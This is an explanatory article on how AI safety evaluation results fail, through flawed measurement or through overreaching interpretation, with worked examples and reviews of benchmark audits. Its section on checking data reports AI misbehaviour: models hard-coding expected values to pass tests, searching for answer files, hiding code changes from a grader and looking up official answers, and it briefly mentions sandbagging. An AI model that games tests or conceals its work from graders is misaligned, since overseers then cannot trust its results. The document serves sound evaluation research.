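# Measurement Failures and Interpretation Failures in AI Safety Evaluations

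## How a test result becomes a claim about risk

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model under set conditions to inform a judgement about its abilities or behaviour. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own evaluations. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

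A judgement that rests on such a test can be wrong for two reasons. A measurement failure occurs when the test produces data too poor for even a careful reader to answer the question. An interpretation failure occurs when the data are adequate but somebody misreads them, summarises them badly or claims more than they support. The two are easy to confuse from outside because both result in a published claim about risk that is false or unproven. How often the fault lies in the interpretation rather than the data is an open question. The answer matters for deciding whether developers, auditors and regulators should next work on better tests or on better arguments from the tests they have.

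### What evaluators test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find a security flaw in a piece of software. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as whether it will give a distressed user instructions for self-harm. A model can have a harmful capability without the propensity to use it, or the reverse. For example, one model may be able to write working malware but refuse every request for it, while another may comply but write code that does not run. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of the propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Bengio and colleagues define evaluations more broadly, as assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, and most writing on dangerous capabilities needs this broader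 definition.

How well a model does in a test also depends on how hard the testers try to get it to succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training used to bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example of how much elicitation can matter. In the first published results of a cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of programming error. Another team then built new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

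### System cards, risk reports and thresholds

Developers publish most of their test results in a system card, sometimes called a model card or model report, which accompanies a new model and includes the developer's safety judgements. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts as an agent, and alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour fits its developer's intentions.

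A risk report is longer and argues for an overall level of risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, the section on misaligned models makes numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow.

Many of these judgements concern thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. A developer that concludes a model falls short of a threshold will often make a rule-out claim, a claim that test results show the model lacks a dangerous capability. Developers cannot always make such a claim. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because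 they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Common rules for AI safety evaluations are recent, and those for running tests are more developed than those for interpreting results. Governments set up what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024; its members are nine countries and the European Union. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The network completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers choosing, running and debugging a test, but expressly leaves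 out interpreting the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that experts have reached little consensus on interpretation.

### The evidence chain

Many people handle a test result between the first question and the final decision. The steps form an evidence chain, and each step leaves a record that someone can check later if the people involved kept it.

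| Step | Who usually acts | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The developer's safety staff, or an outside evaluator | A test plan and the policy that sets the threshold |
| Task | Test writers, often at another organisation | Tasks, answer keys and grading rules |
| Run | Engineers | Settings, and logs of what the model and its tools did |
| Score | A program, a human expert or another AI model | A mark for each task |
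| Statistical summary | Analysts | Totals, averages and margins of error |
| Inference about risk | Safety staff and managers, sometimes with outside reviewers | Internal memos or a risk report |
| Published summary | The developer's writers, then journalists | A system card, announcements, news stories |
| Decision | Executives, sometimes officials | A release, a delay or a set of safeguards |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks without human help. Company policy requires extra safeguards before release if a model can break into a small firm's network unaided. The safety team cannot test the model on real firms, so it buys 40 practice networks, each containing a hidden file that the model must find and copy. The network of institutes advises evaluators to define at this stage exactly what they want to measure and to justify their choice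 of tasks. This advice concerns construct validity, which is how well a test captures the ability its users say it measures.

The team also decides in advance how to interpret the score. Its security experts judge that a model able to break into a real small firm would get into at least half of the practice networks. The team will therefore count fewer than 20 successes as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The experts' judgement is the warrant, the stated reason why a result supports a claim.

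An engineer then connects the model to a command line, gives it one attempt at each network and logs every command and reply. A short program checks whether the model copied the right file, and records 12 passes and 28 failures. An analyst calculates a success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45% if the 40 networks are a fair sample of similar ones.

The results so far describe only the test. The safety team now has to decide what 30% means for real firms, which more arithmetic can't settle. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but real tasks do not come from a standard set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties the significance of a dangerous-capability test to whether the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions that matter for the harm in question.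 The team decides that the test result is good enough grounds for a conclusion about real firms, and that the model is probably below the threshold. The system card has room for only one line, so someone shortens this to "The model lacks the ability to break into computer networks." The executives release the model without the extra safeguards.

A conclusion about risk can depend more on inference than on any test score. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached saturation, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that the tests no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. It claimed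 that the model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and argued from this that the overall risk from automated research and development was very low. That conclusion could be no more reliable than the survey answers. Staff who use a model every day may judge it well, but 16 people are a small sample, and employees of the developer have an interest in the result.

Outsiders usually see only the later records in the chain. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. In response, it has given a METR team employee-like access and let METR publish its conclusions. Before that arrangement, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using nonpublic evidence from Anthropic, published documents and its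 own measurements. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders with such access try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Anyone without such access has only the published line and perhaps the score, which would not be enough to find out what had gone wrong in the invented example.

### Run the test again, or rewrite the claim

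Suppose the command-line tool was faulty and cut off every reply after a few lines, so the model often could not see the results of its own commands. No error message appeared, and nobody noticed. Some of the 28 failures may reflect a real lack of skill, but nobody can tell from the logs which ones, because the missing text also threw off the model's next moves. With a working tool, the model might have got into 14 networks or 34. The team's threshold of 20 lies between those numbers, so the team still cannot tell which side of it the model falls on. The developer has to repair the tool and run the test again, because rewording the claim would not settle the question.

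Suppose instead that the command line worked, the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, and 12 out of 40 is a sound score. The published line is still wrong, because a model that broke into 12 practice networks has some ability to break into networks, even though it failed on the other 28. Barnett and Thiergart explain that success at a task shows that a model has the capability, but failure alone is not strong evidence that it lacks it, since other tools, prompts or training might yet bring success.

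The sentence reporting the result needs correcting. Running the test again would cost money and return much the same score. On the day the test ended, the developer already had the information it needed to write, "With one attempt at each, the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, fewer than the 20 we would expect from a model able to break into a small firm."

Drawing on her training as a biochemist, Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a result can be valid without supporting a broader claim based on it, so readers should ask what the experimenters measured and which claims that supports. In one of her examples, a model is tested on finding errors that someone has added to published laboratory protocols. She argues that success on such tests is not direct evidence that the model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. She does not treat this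 as a criticism of the tests, which may be well designed for what they measure.

Most real cases are less tidy than the invented one and need a fuller test to classify, partly because one claim can have both faults. The word "lacks" would also have been wrong with the broken command line. Correcting it would have removed a false statement, but the developer would have known no more about the threshold than before.

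### Errors in both directions

Both versions of the example could make the model look safer than it is. Errors at the same points in the chain can also make it look more dangerous. If the test writers had left copies of the hidden files in a folder the model could open, some of the 12 passes would show only that the model could read a folder, and the developer would need to rerun the test without those copies. If the score was sound but a newspaper announced that the model could hack any company, only the headline would need correcting.

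Bengio and colleagues describe mechanisms that distort scores in both directions. Scores come out too high when a model uses shortcuts to pick the right answers in a multiple-choice test or has seen the questions in training. Models can also underperform in a test compared with other settings, a pattern called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. Understating the danger can lead to a model being deployed without the safeguards it needs. Overstating it can keep a useful model from people who would benefit, draw safety staff away from worse problems and make the next warning easier to dismiss.

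The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of both kinds of failure. On interpretation, it says the companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety. On measurement, it says they elicit capabilities too weakly and so underestimate their models, and that they disclose too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

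A more systematic comparison gives the first complaint some support. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. They found that none of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have to give up its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Those conclusions could still be true, and the developers may have had good reasons that they did not publish, so poorly explained claims should not all be counted as wrong.

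## Telling the two kinds of failure apart

An auditor can classify a disputed claim by comparing it with the records that existed when the claim was made. This takes some discipline, because anyone who knows the outcome is tempted to blame whichever step now looks foolish.

### A procedure with four outcomes

The auditor first copies the claim word for word, with its date, and writes beside it the question the testers set out to answer. The two often differ. In the invented example of the 40 practice networks, the testers asked about a small firm's network, but the system card made a claim about computer networks in general. The auditor has to take the question from records older than the result, such as the test plan or the policy that sets the threshold. Otherwise a developer whose test failed to answer the original question could claim afterwards that the test was meant to answer an easier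 one.

Next, the auditor lists everything that the people behind the claim had on record when they made it, including tasks, settings, logs, scores, earlier results and their own notes on what might have gone wrong. The auditor leaves out anything discovered later, unless somebody could have found it at the time by reading those records.

The auditor then imagines a careful reader who knows the subject and some statistics but has only the frozen evidence. If this reader could not answer the question without new or repaired data, there was a measurement failure. If this reader could have written a better-supported claim than the published one, there was an interpretation failure. "We cannot tell" counts as a better-supported claim when the data are too poor for anything stronger, so a single claim can have both failures.

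| Outcome | Could the frozen evidence answer the question? | Could a careful reader have written a better-supported claim? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement failure | No | No | Repair the test and run it again |
| Interpretation failure | Yes | Yes | Rewrite the claim |
| Both | No | Yes | Withdraw or narrow the claim now, then collect new data |
| Neither | Yes | No | None, unless later evidence contradicts the claim |

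In the earlier example, a careful reader of the logs would have noticed that the faulty command line had cut off replies and would have called the test inconclusive. A developer that published a verdict therefore had both a measurement failure and an interpretation failure. If the fault had left no trace in any log, even a careful reader would have missed it, and the developer would have had only a measurement failure. A developer that noticed the fault and reported only that the test was inconclusive would also have had only a measurement failure.

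"Neither" covers sound claims, including a few that are false. Suppose a model would get into half of all networks like the practice ones, which is exactly the team's threshold. In a fair random draw of 40 networks, it would still get into 12 or fewer about once in 120 draws. A team that got this result and reported that the model was probably below the threshold would be wrong, though nobody had made a mistake. Chance can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that would get into only 30% of such networks would get into 20 or more of the 40 about once in 160 draws.

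A wrong answer key is a borderline case, because the model's answers may be intact and only the marks wrong. It counts as a measurement failure because correcting the marks repairs the data, which is easy if the testers saved the answers. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) similarly treats a rubric that mis-scores the observed answers as a fault that arises before anyone tries to generalise from them.

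A classification made from public documents is provisional, because the developer may have had good reasons that it did not publish. Anyone who codes many claims needs a way to record that doubt.

### Good support and true conclusions

The procedure judges how well the evidence supported a claim, which is a separate matter from whether the claim was true. Suppose a developer concludes that its model is below a threshold:

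| | The model is below the threshold | The model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supported the conclusion | Right verdict on good grounds | Wrong verdict by chance, with neither failure |
| The evidence did not support it | Right verdict on poor grounds, which is still a failure | Wrong verdict on poor grounds |

Poor evidence for a correct verdict is easy to overlook, since the developer releases the model and nothing bad happens. The staff may then trust the same test with the next model, even though it could not have detected a danger in this one if there had been any.

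Reynolds gives an example from legal research. Vendors advertised tools that look up documents before answering as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how the tools were built. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, which showed that the advertisements were false, but the claim was poorly supported even before that. If the vendors knew how their tools worked but had not counted errors, they made a measurement failure, because their evidence could not show whether the tools hallucinated. They also made an interpretation failure, because they claimed more than that evidence supported. Both failures would have existed even if the researchers had later found no hallucinations.

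### The objection from validity theory

Specialists in educational and psychological testing have a serious objection to this procedure. The dominant view in their field is that nobody can judge whether data are adequate without knowing what the data are for. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick restated his 1989 definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on test scores, and added that validity is not a property of the test itself. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Kane treated an interpretation as an argument from scores to conclusions and possibly decisions, which is valid to the extent that its reasoning is sound. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he divided validation into stating the argument and then testing its assumptions. The 2014 US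 testing standards also define validity by the support for an interpretation and a proposed use, and Shepard (2016) defends this definition as a sign of progress after a century of disagreement.

If this view is right, there may be no such thing as a measurement failure, because any data will support some claim if the claim is narrow enough. The spoiled test supports the statement, "With a tool that cut off every reply after a few lines, the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks." So one could say the data were fine and the developer claimed too much. One could also reverse the argument and blame every overstatement on the testers for not collecting better data.

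The reply is to specify the question before judging the data. Data are adequate if a careful reader could use them to answer that question as firmly as the decision requires. The sentence about the faulty tool is true and well supported, but the developer needed to know which side of the threshold its model was on, and the sentence doesn't help with that. This reply accepts most of what Messick and Kane say. It treats measurement failure as a relation between data and a question, so data that are useless for one purpose can be adequate for another.

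Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, have a notation that makes the relation more exact:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion that follows if the assumptions hold. To conclude from 12 successes in 40 that its model would get into roughly 30% of similar networks, the team has to assume that the developer did not train the model on these networks, that the 40 are independent and fairly drawn from the wider set, and that 40 is enough for the precision it wants. To draw a conclusion about real firms, the team also needs the experts' judgement about how practice networks compare with real ones.

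An evaluation has a measurement failure when no well-supported assumptions lead from its measurements to an answer. It has an interpretation failure when its published conclusion rests on unsupported assumptions, and better-supported ones would have led from the same measurements to a different conclusion.

A rival school treats validity as a property of tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By that standard, the test with the faulty command line was a bad measure of hacking skill whatever anyone claimed about it, because the fault could change the score while the skill stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka see the two schools as complementary, with Borsboom and colleagues describing what validity is and Kane describing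 how to find out whether an inference has it.

One remaining problem with fixing the question is who decides what it is. Test plans may be vague or unpublished, and two auditors who read the same policy could state the question differently and therefore disagree about how to classify the same claim. Each auditor can at least write down the question they used, so that others can see where they disagree.

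The other problem is deciding how much support is enough. In *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft ask reviewers to grade whether evidence supports a claim, partially supports it, does not support it, contradicts it or leaves it indeterminate. They set no universal passing score because different decisions need different evidence. In their example, one verified case of a model giving usable help with building a chemical weapon may be enough reason to restrict access, even though it doesn't show how often this would happen. An auditor therefore has to know which decision the claim served, and some borderline cases will still require judgement.

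### Matching the claim to the evidence

Validity theory also helps evaluators work out which claims a score can support. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that they can only measure indirectly. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

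Claims about what the testers measured mainly need content validity, meaning that the test covers the relevant cases, and external validity, meaning that the result holds in other settings. A claim about a different criterion should also have criterion validity, which is evidence that test scores predict that criterion or agree with an accepted standard for it. For example, a researcher could check whether good scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems predict good scores on textbook algebra without having to decide what mathematical reasoning is.

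A claim about a construct also needs construct validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues divide into three parts. The test should reflect the structure of the quality it is meant to measure, its scores should agree with other measures of that quality, and the scores should not simply track something else, such as memory. The fifth kind of validity on their list, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the interpretation.

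The group applied this scheme to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only 65%. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a later brief for policymakers, compare three claims that someone might make from a high score:

- The model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score mostly supports this.
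- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, including results from other fields and from questions without a list of options.
- The model has general reasoning abilities. The score largely fails to support this.

Batalis uses an example to show why the list of options matters. Many people who cannot name the capital of Laos can pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

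These verdicts are subjective, as the group acknowledges, and its two publications are not quite consistent. The researchers write in the paper that nobody has verified whether GPQA results generalise to other multiple-choice science tests, but in the brief they write that GPQA has demonstrated generalisation to other graduate-level assessments. Someone who read only the brief would be more confident in the narrowest claim than the paper warrants.

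The scheme lets evaluators keep useful results even when the claims based on them are bad. Salaudeen and colleagues object to rejecting a test because it fails to measure some broad quality, when it might still support a narrower claim. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

However, a weakness in one kind of validity can lead to either kind of failure. If testers set out to measure general reasoning and used only GPQA, the weak construct validity is a measurement failure. If they set out to measure performance on multiple-choice science questions, and a press officer then presented the results as a measure of general reasoning, the same weakness leads to an interpretation failure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) comes closer to the distinction by separating construct validity from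 inference validity, which concerns which claims the observations justify.

In Batalis's main example, researchers treat some cells and use a Western blot, a technique for detecting a particular protein, to compare them with untreated cells. The treated cells contain less of the protein, and the researchers write that the treatment suppresses its production. But the blot measures only how much protein is there. The treated cells might be making less of it or breaking it down faster.

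This is an interpretation failure because a careful reader could have written that treated cells contain less of the protein. The blot was enough if the researchers only wanted to know whether the treatment changes the amount of protein. If they wanted to know about production, this is also a measurement failure, because even a well-run blot leaves that question open and they need the additional experiments that Batalis suggests.

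### Three hard cases

#### Weak elicitation that the testers knew about

Suppose testers give a model a bare prompt and one attempt at each task, and the model fails most of them. The testers suspect that better tools would have raised the score, and they say so in their notes.

Suppose evaluators want to know what a model can do at its best, but they test it with only a bare prompt and it fails most tasks. This is a measurement failure, because the low score doesn't show what the model could do with more effort from the evaluators. If the system card then states flatly that the model lacks the skill, that is also an interpretation failure, because the evaluators' notes are part of the evidence and a careful reader would have limited the claim to the set-up they used. A caveat in an appendix shows that the evaluators knew about this limitation, but it does not correct the flat claim. If the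 system card had said that the model failed most tasks with a bare prompt and that more effort might change the result, only the measurement failure would remain.

Messick described a similar problem in schools. When a test of subject knowledge requires too much reading, weak readers get scores that understate what they know. He called this irrelevant difficulty. The opposite is irrelevant easiness, where stray clues or familiar material raise scores, as the copies of the hidden files would have done in the network test.

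The classification changes if the model passes, because weak elicitation does not undermine the conclusion that a model has a skill. Weak elicitation also may not matter if the testers only wanted to know what a casual user would get from the model, because a casual user would also type a bare prompt. In real disputes, the parties may disagree about both how weak the elicitation was and what follows from it.

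#### A saturated test

Suppose an older model solved 38 of 40 tasks and a new one solves 39, and the developer reports that the new model is no more capable than the old one. A saturated test cannot support that claim, since the new model might be slightly better or far better. Salaudeen and colleagues call this problem restricted range, which means that scores so close together cannot be used to find out how the thing measured relates to anything else. The saturated test is a measurement failure, and confidently claiming that nothing has changed is also an interpretation failure, because anyone can see from the scores that the test is near its ceiling.

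A report can just as easily overstate the danger. Suppose the tasks are all easier than the work that would cause real harm, and the developer had planned to treat a low score as reassurance. A score of 39 removes that reassurance, but it does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. A headline saying that it has would also combine both failures. It would be better supported to say that the test can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The remaining problem is then a measurement failure, which a harder test might fix.

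A saturated test can still provide useful evidence. If the experts had good reasons to place the hardest tasks above the threshold, a score of 39 is strong evidence that the model has reached it, and the developer doesn't need a harder test to decide on safeguards. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. MNIST is of little use for ranking today's best systems, but their scores show that they can read handwritten digits of that kind.

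#### A test of a related but different skill

In a case like Batalis's example of the laboratory protocols, a developer wants to know whether its model could help a novice with failed experiments, and the model does well at finding errors added to protocols. If the developer already has a study showing that scores on finding errors predict success at helping novices, the data can answer the question, at least for models and users like those in the study. Without such a study, the result leaves the question open. If the developer still announces that the model can, or cannot, help with failed experiments, it adds an interpretation failure.

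A longer version of the same test would not help. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the theory that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well with the theory that emeralds examined after some future date will be blue. Examining more emeralds before that date cannot show which theory is right. In the same way, results from 400 more protocols with added errors would fit both "the model understands experiments" and "the model notices when a published text has been altered", and only a different kind of task could separate the two.

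Palia and colleagues say that when a test does not measure the risk that matters, evaluators can either redesign the test or narrow the claim to what it did measure. Narrowing the claim is quicker and fixes the interpretation failure, but if the decision depends on the broader claim, the test has to be redesigned. Sometimes the testers made no mistake. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes metrics that people measure consistently and report accurately, where the failure occurs only when somebody uses them as evidence for a different claim. If the developer had asked only about errors in protocols, and a newspaper had reported the result as evidence about failed experiments, the newspaper would have made the interpretation failure.

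Adding a second sound study does not always close the gap. Reynolds writes this as a formula:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the inference C has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that makes C₁ and then C₂. The combined inference may lack enough support even if each step has it. One team might show that a model answers questions about legal texts supplied to it, and another might show that lawyers catch most errors in memos drafted by a product that searches for its own sources. The first result is not a premise of the second, although both studies concern "legal work". To check whether two studies can be combined, Reynolds compares the system each one tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Where these differ, combining the studies requires separate evidence that the difference does not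 matter.

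## Checking the data: weak elicitation and faulty tasks

Anyone who suspects that a developer misread its results should first check whether the results were valid. This mostly means reading transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. A final score doesn't show whether a model failed because it chose a bad plan or because its browser crashed.

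An auditor can start with the model's set-up, move on to the grader and the tasks, and finish by comparing the score with somebody else's. Each fault tends to leave its own signs:

| Fault | Signs in transcripts | Signs in scores | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tools or too few attempts | The model writes code it cannot run, or fails differently each time | A jump with better tools or more attempts | Too low |
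| Formatting trouble | The right answer appears, but not in the form the grader expects | Zeros on tasks the model solved | Too low |
| Early stopping | The model hands in partial work with time left | Many short, half-finished runs | Too low |
| Silent breakdown | Blank replies, crashes, error messages | Failures bunched together in time or around one tool | Too low |
| Grader error | The mark contradicts the work | Empty answers pass, or correct ones fail | Either |
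| Impossible task | Every model meets the same obstacle | Zeros for all models, even on an easy task | Too low |
| Cheating | The model looks for answer files or edits the tests | Passes on hard tasks but not on easier ones | Too high |
| Contamination | The answer appears without the work it needs | A drop on newly written tasks | Too high |

These signs are only reasons to look more closely. If every model fails a task, the task may be impossible or just hard.

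### The model's set-up

Testers can hold a model back without meaning to. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Across 21,730 runs, the scaffolding often changed the result. Scaffolding built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose version in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another, so a tester who used only one scaffold would have underrated one of the two groups. Letting a model reason for longer, however, left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

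The number of attempts allowed can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

Formatting problems often come from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, one benchmark in the study by Kapoor and colleagues, required models to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field as false. Some models therefore entered their explanation for not answering as the answer, which lowered their scores. The benchmark also prohibited guessing, and some models followed this so literally that they withheld correct answers they had already found.

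Early stopping is harder to classify. Anthropic noted in its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the model tended to finish attacks on practice networks after extracting only part of the data. A real user could tell the model to carry on, so testers who want to know its best performance should try that too. If the model still gives up after several reasonable prompts, giving up is part of what the test is meant to measure. (A model may also hold back because it recognises a test, which is a separate problem.)

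The same doubt applies when models fail to follow instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found that in more than 60% of failed tasks on two benchmarks, the model's final answer broke an explicit instruction. Flaws in the benchmarks may explain some of those failures, but a model that ignores a clear request has made a real mistake. METR warns in its guide to evaluating autonomy that testers who wrongly dismiss failures as spurious may overestimate a model.

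Software failures are easy to miss because the grader usually records them as wrong answers. For example, a model provider may limit how many requests a tester can send. If a request exceeds the limit and the scaffold neither retries it nor reports the error, the model gets a zero for a question it never had a chance to answer. Kapoor and colleagues used an AI tool to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the model had encountered at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

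The models might have failed even without the errors, so the share of undeserved failures may be lower than 40%. To find out, the researchers would have had to fix the error in each run and replay it from the obstacle onwards, which they could not afford.

### Graders and tasks

Even with a good set-up, a score is unreliable if the task or the grading is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that a model can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the model solved the task.

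They applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks for agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. The errors went in both directions:

- In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service, a program that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Those tasks were impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader only checked that nothing had changed. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the same section.
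- KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics chips, used too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, let models overwrite the files used for marking. A model could score 100% without solving anything.
- WebArena, a test of using websites, overstated performance by between 1.4% and 5.2%, partly because an AI grader accepted empty replies.
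- OSWorld, a test of using a computer, relied on live websites that had since changed. This broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and understated the performance of one leading agent by 28 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task, which proves that a solution exists, and looking at odd results in early trials. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents passed a certain kind of task every time because they could reach a server through an unintended route. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

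Cheating usually shows up in the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of agents looking up the official answer online instead of working it out. Cheating can also hide a real skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 3.7 had to speed up a program and made it seven times faster without cheating, compared with four times for the human baseline. It then broke part of the program trying to speed it up further, and wrote the expected values into the code to pass the tests. The final version was slower than the one it had produced without cheating. A grader that checked only the final version would have given a false pass and missed the model's best work.

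Asking the model what it did helps but cannot replace reading the transcripts. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, and asked it to summarize the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, so an auditor who relied on its summaries would have missed about one case in 26.

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or answers in advance. Sometimes the testers supply them by accident. Kapoor and colleagues used an official scaffold for τ-bench that gave the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. They discovered this only after spending about $1,000, and discarded all the results from that scaffold. Contamination during training is harder to detect, because the only sign of it in a transcript may be a quick correct answer.

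Testers can reduce that risk by writing new tasks and keeping them private. Anthropic did this for one group of cybersecurity challenges, which outside experts wrote. Sonnet 3.7 still cheated on one of them by searching the computer for the file that contained the answer.

### What later audits found

Two larger audits from 2026 give a better idea of how common these faults are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged that 15.3% of these marks were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Another 3.3% were unclear.

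The faults differed between benchmarks. WebArena's grader wrongly marked 5 of 23 runs as failures, including one in which the agent correctly listed the five book recommendations it had to find. On AssistantBench, 5 of 23 runs involved broken tasks. In one, a restaurant search ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena, which checks specific records in office software, had no detected errors in 24 runs. These differences are rough estimates because each benchmark had so few runs.

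Two AI models from different companies labelled all 150 runs and disagreed on 74 of them, about the mark or the type of failure. Two groups of people then assessed those 74 runs and 30 others. That much disagreement between the two models is a reason not to leave such audits to AI alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding faulty tasks, also counts AI judges as a source of measurement error.

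Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks and the error rates found by Dong and colleagues apply to its 70 failures. About 7.5 of those failures should have been passes, and about 3.3 came from broken tasks that should not count. The corrected score would be about 39%. But Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they could not say how many passes were also wrong. Enough false passes would bring the corrected score back to 30% or lower.

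*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) covers far more tasks, but its findings are less certain. An AI agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where about half of the reported faults concerned the marking.

These rates may be too high. When the researchers compared the tool's findings with three lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% fully matched an item on the list, or 52% to 71% if partial matches counted. The true accuracy is probably better, because the lists were incomplete and the tool found real faults that were not on them. It found 63% to 83% of the known faults. All three lists came from benchmarks for science or command-line work, so they provide little support for the figure on safety tests.

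Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. Faulty tasks may therefore have made models look weaker than they were. But if the tool flagged hard tasks more often than easy ones, that could explain part of the rise.

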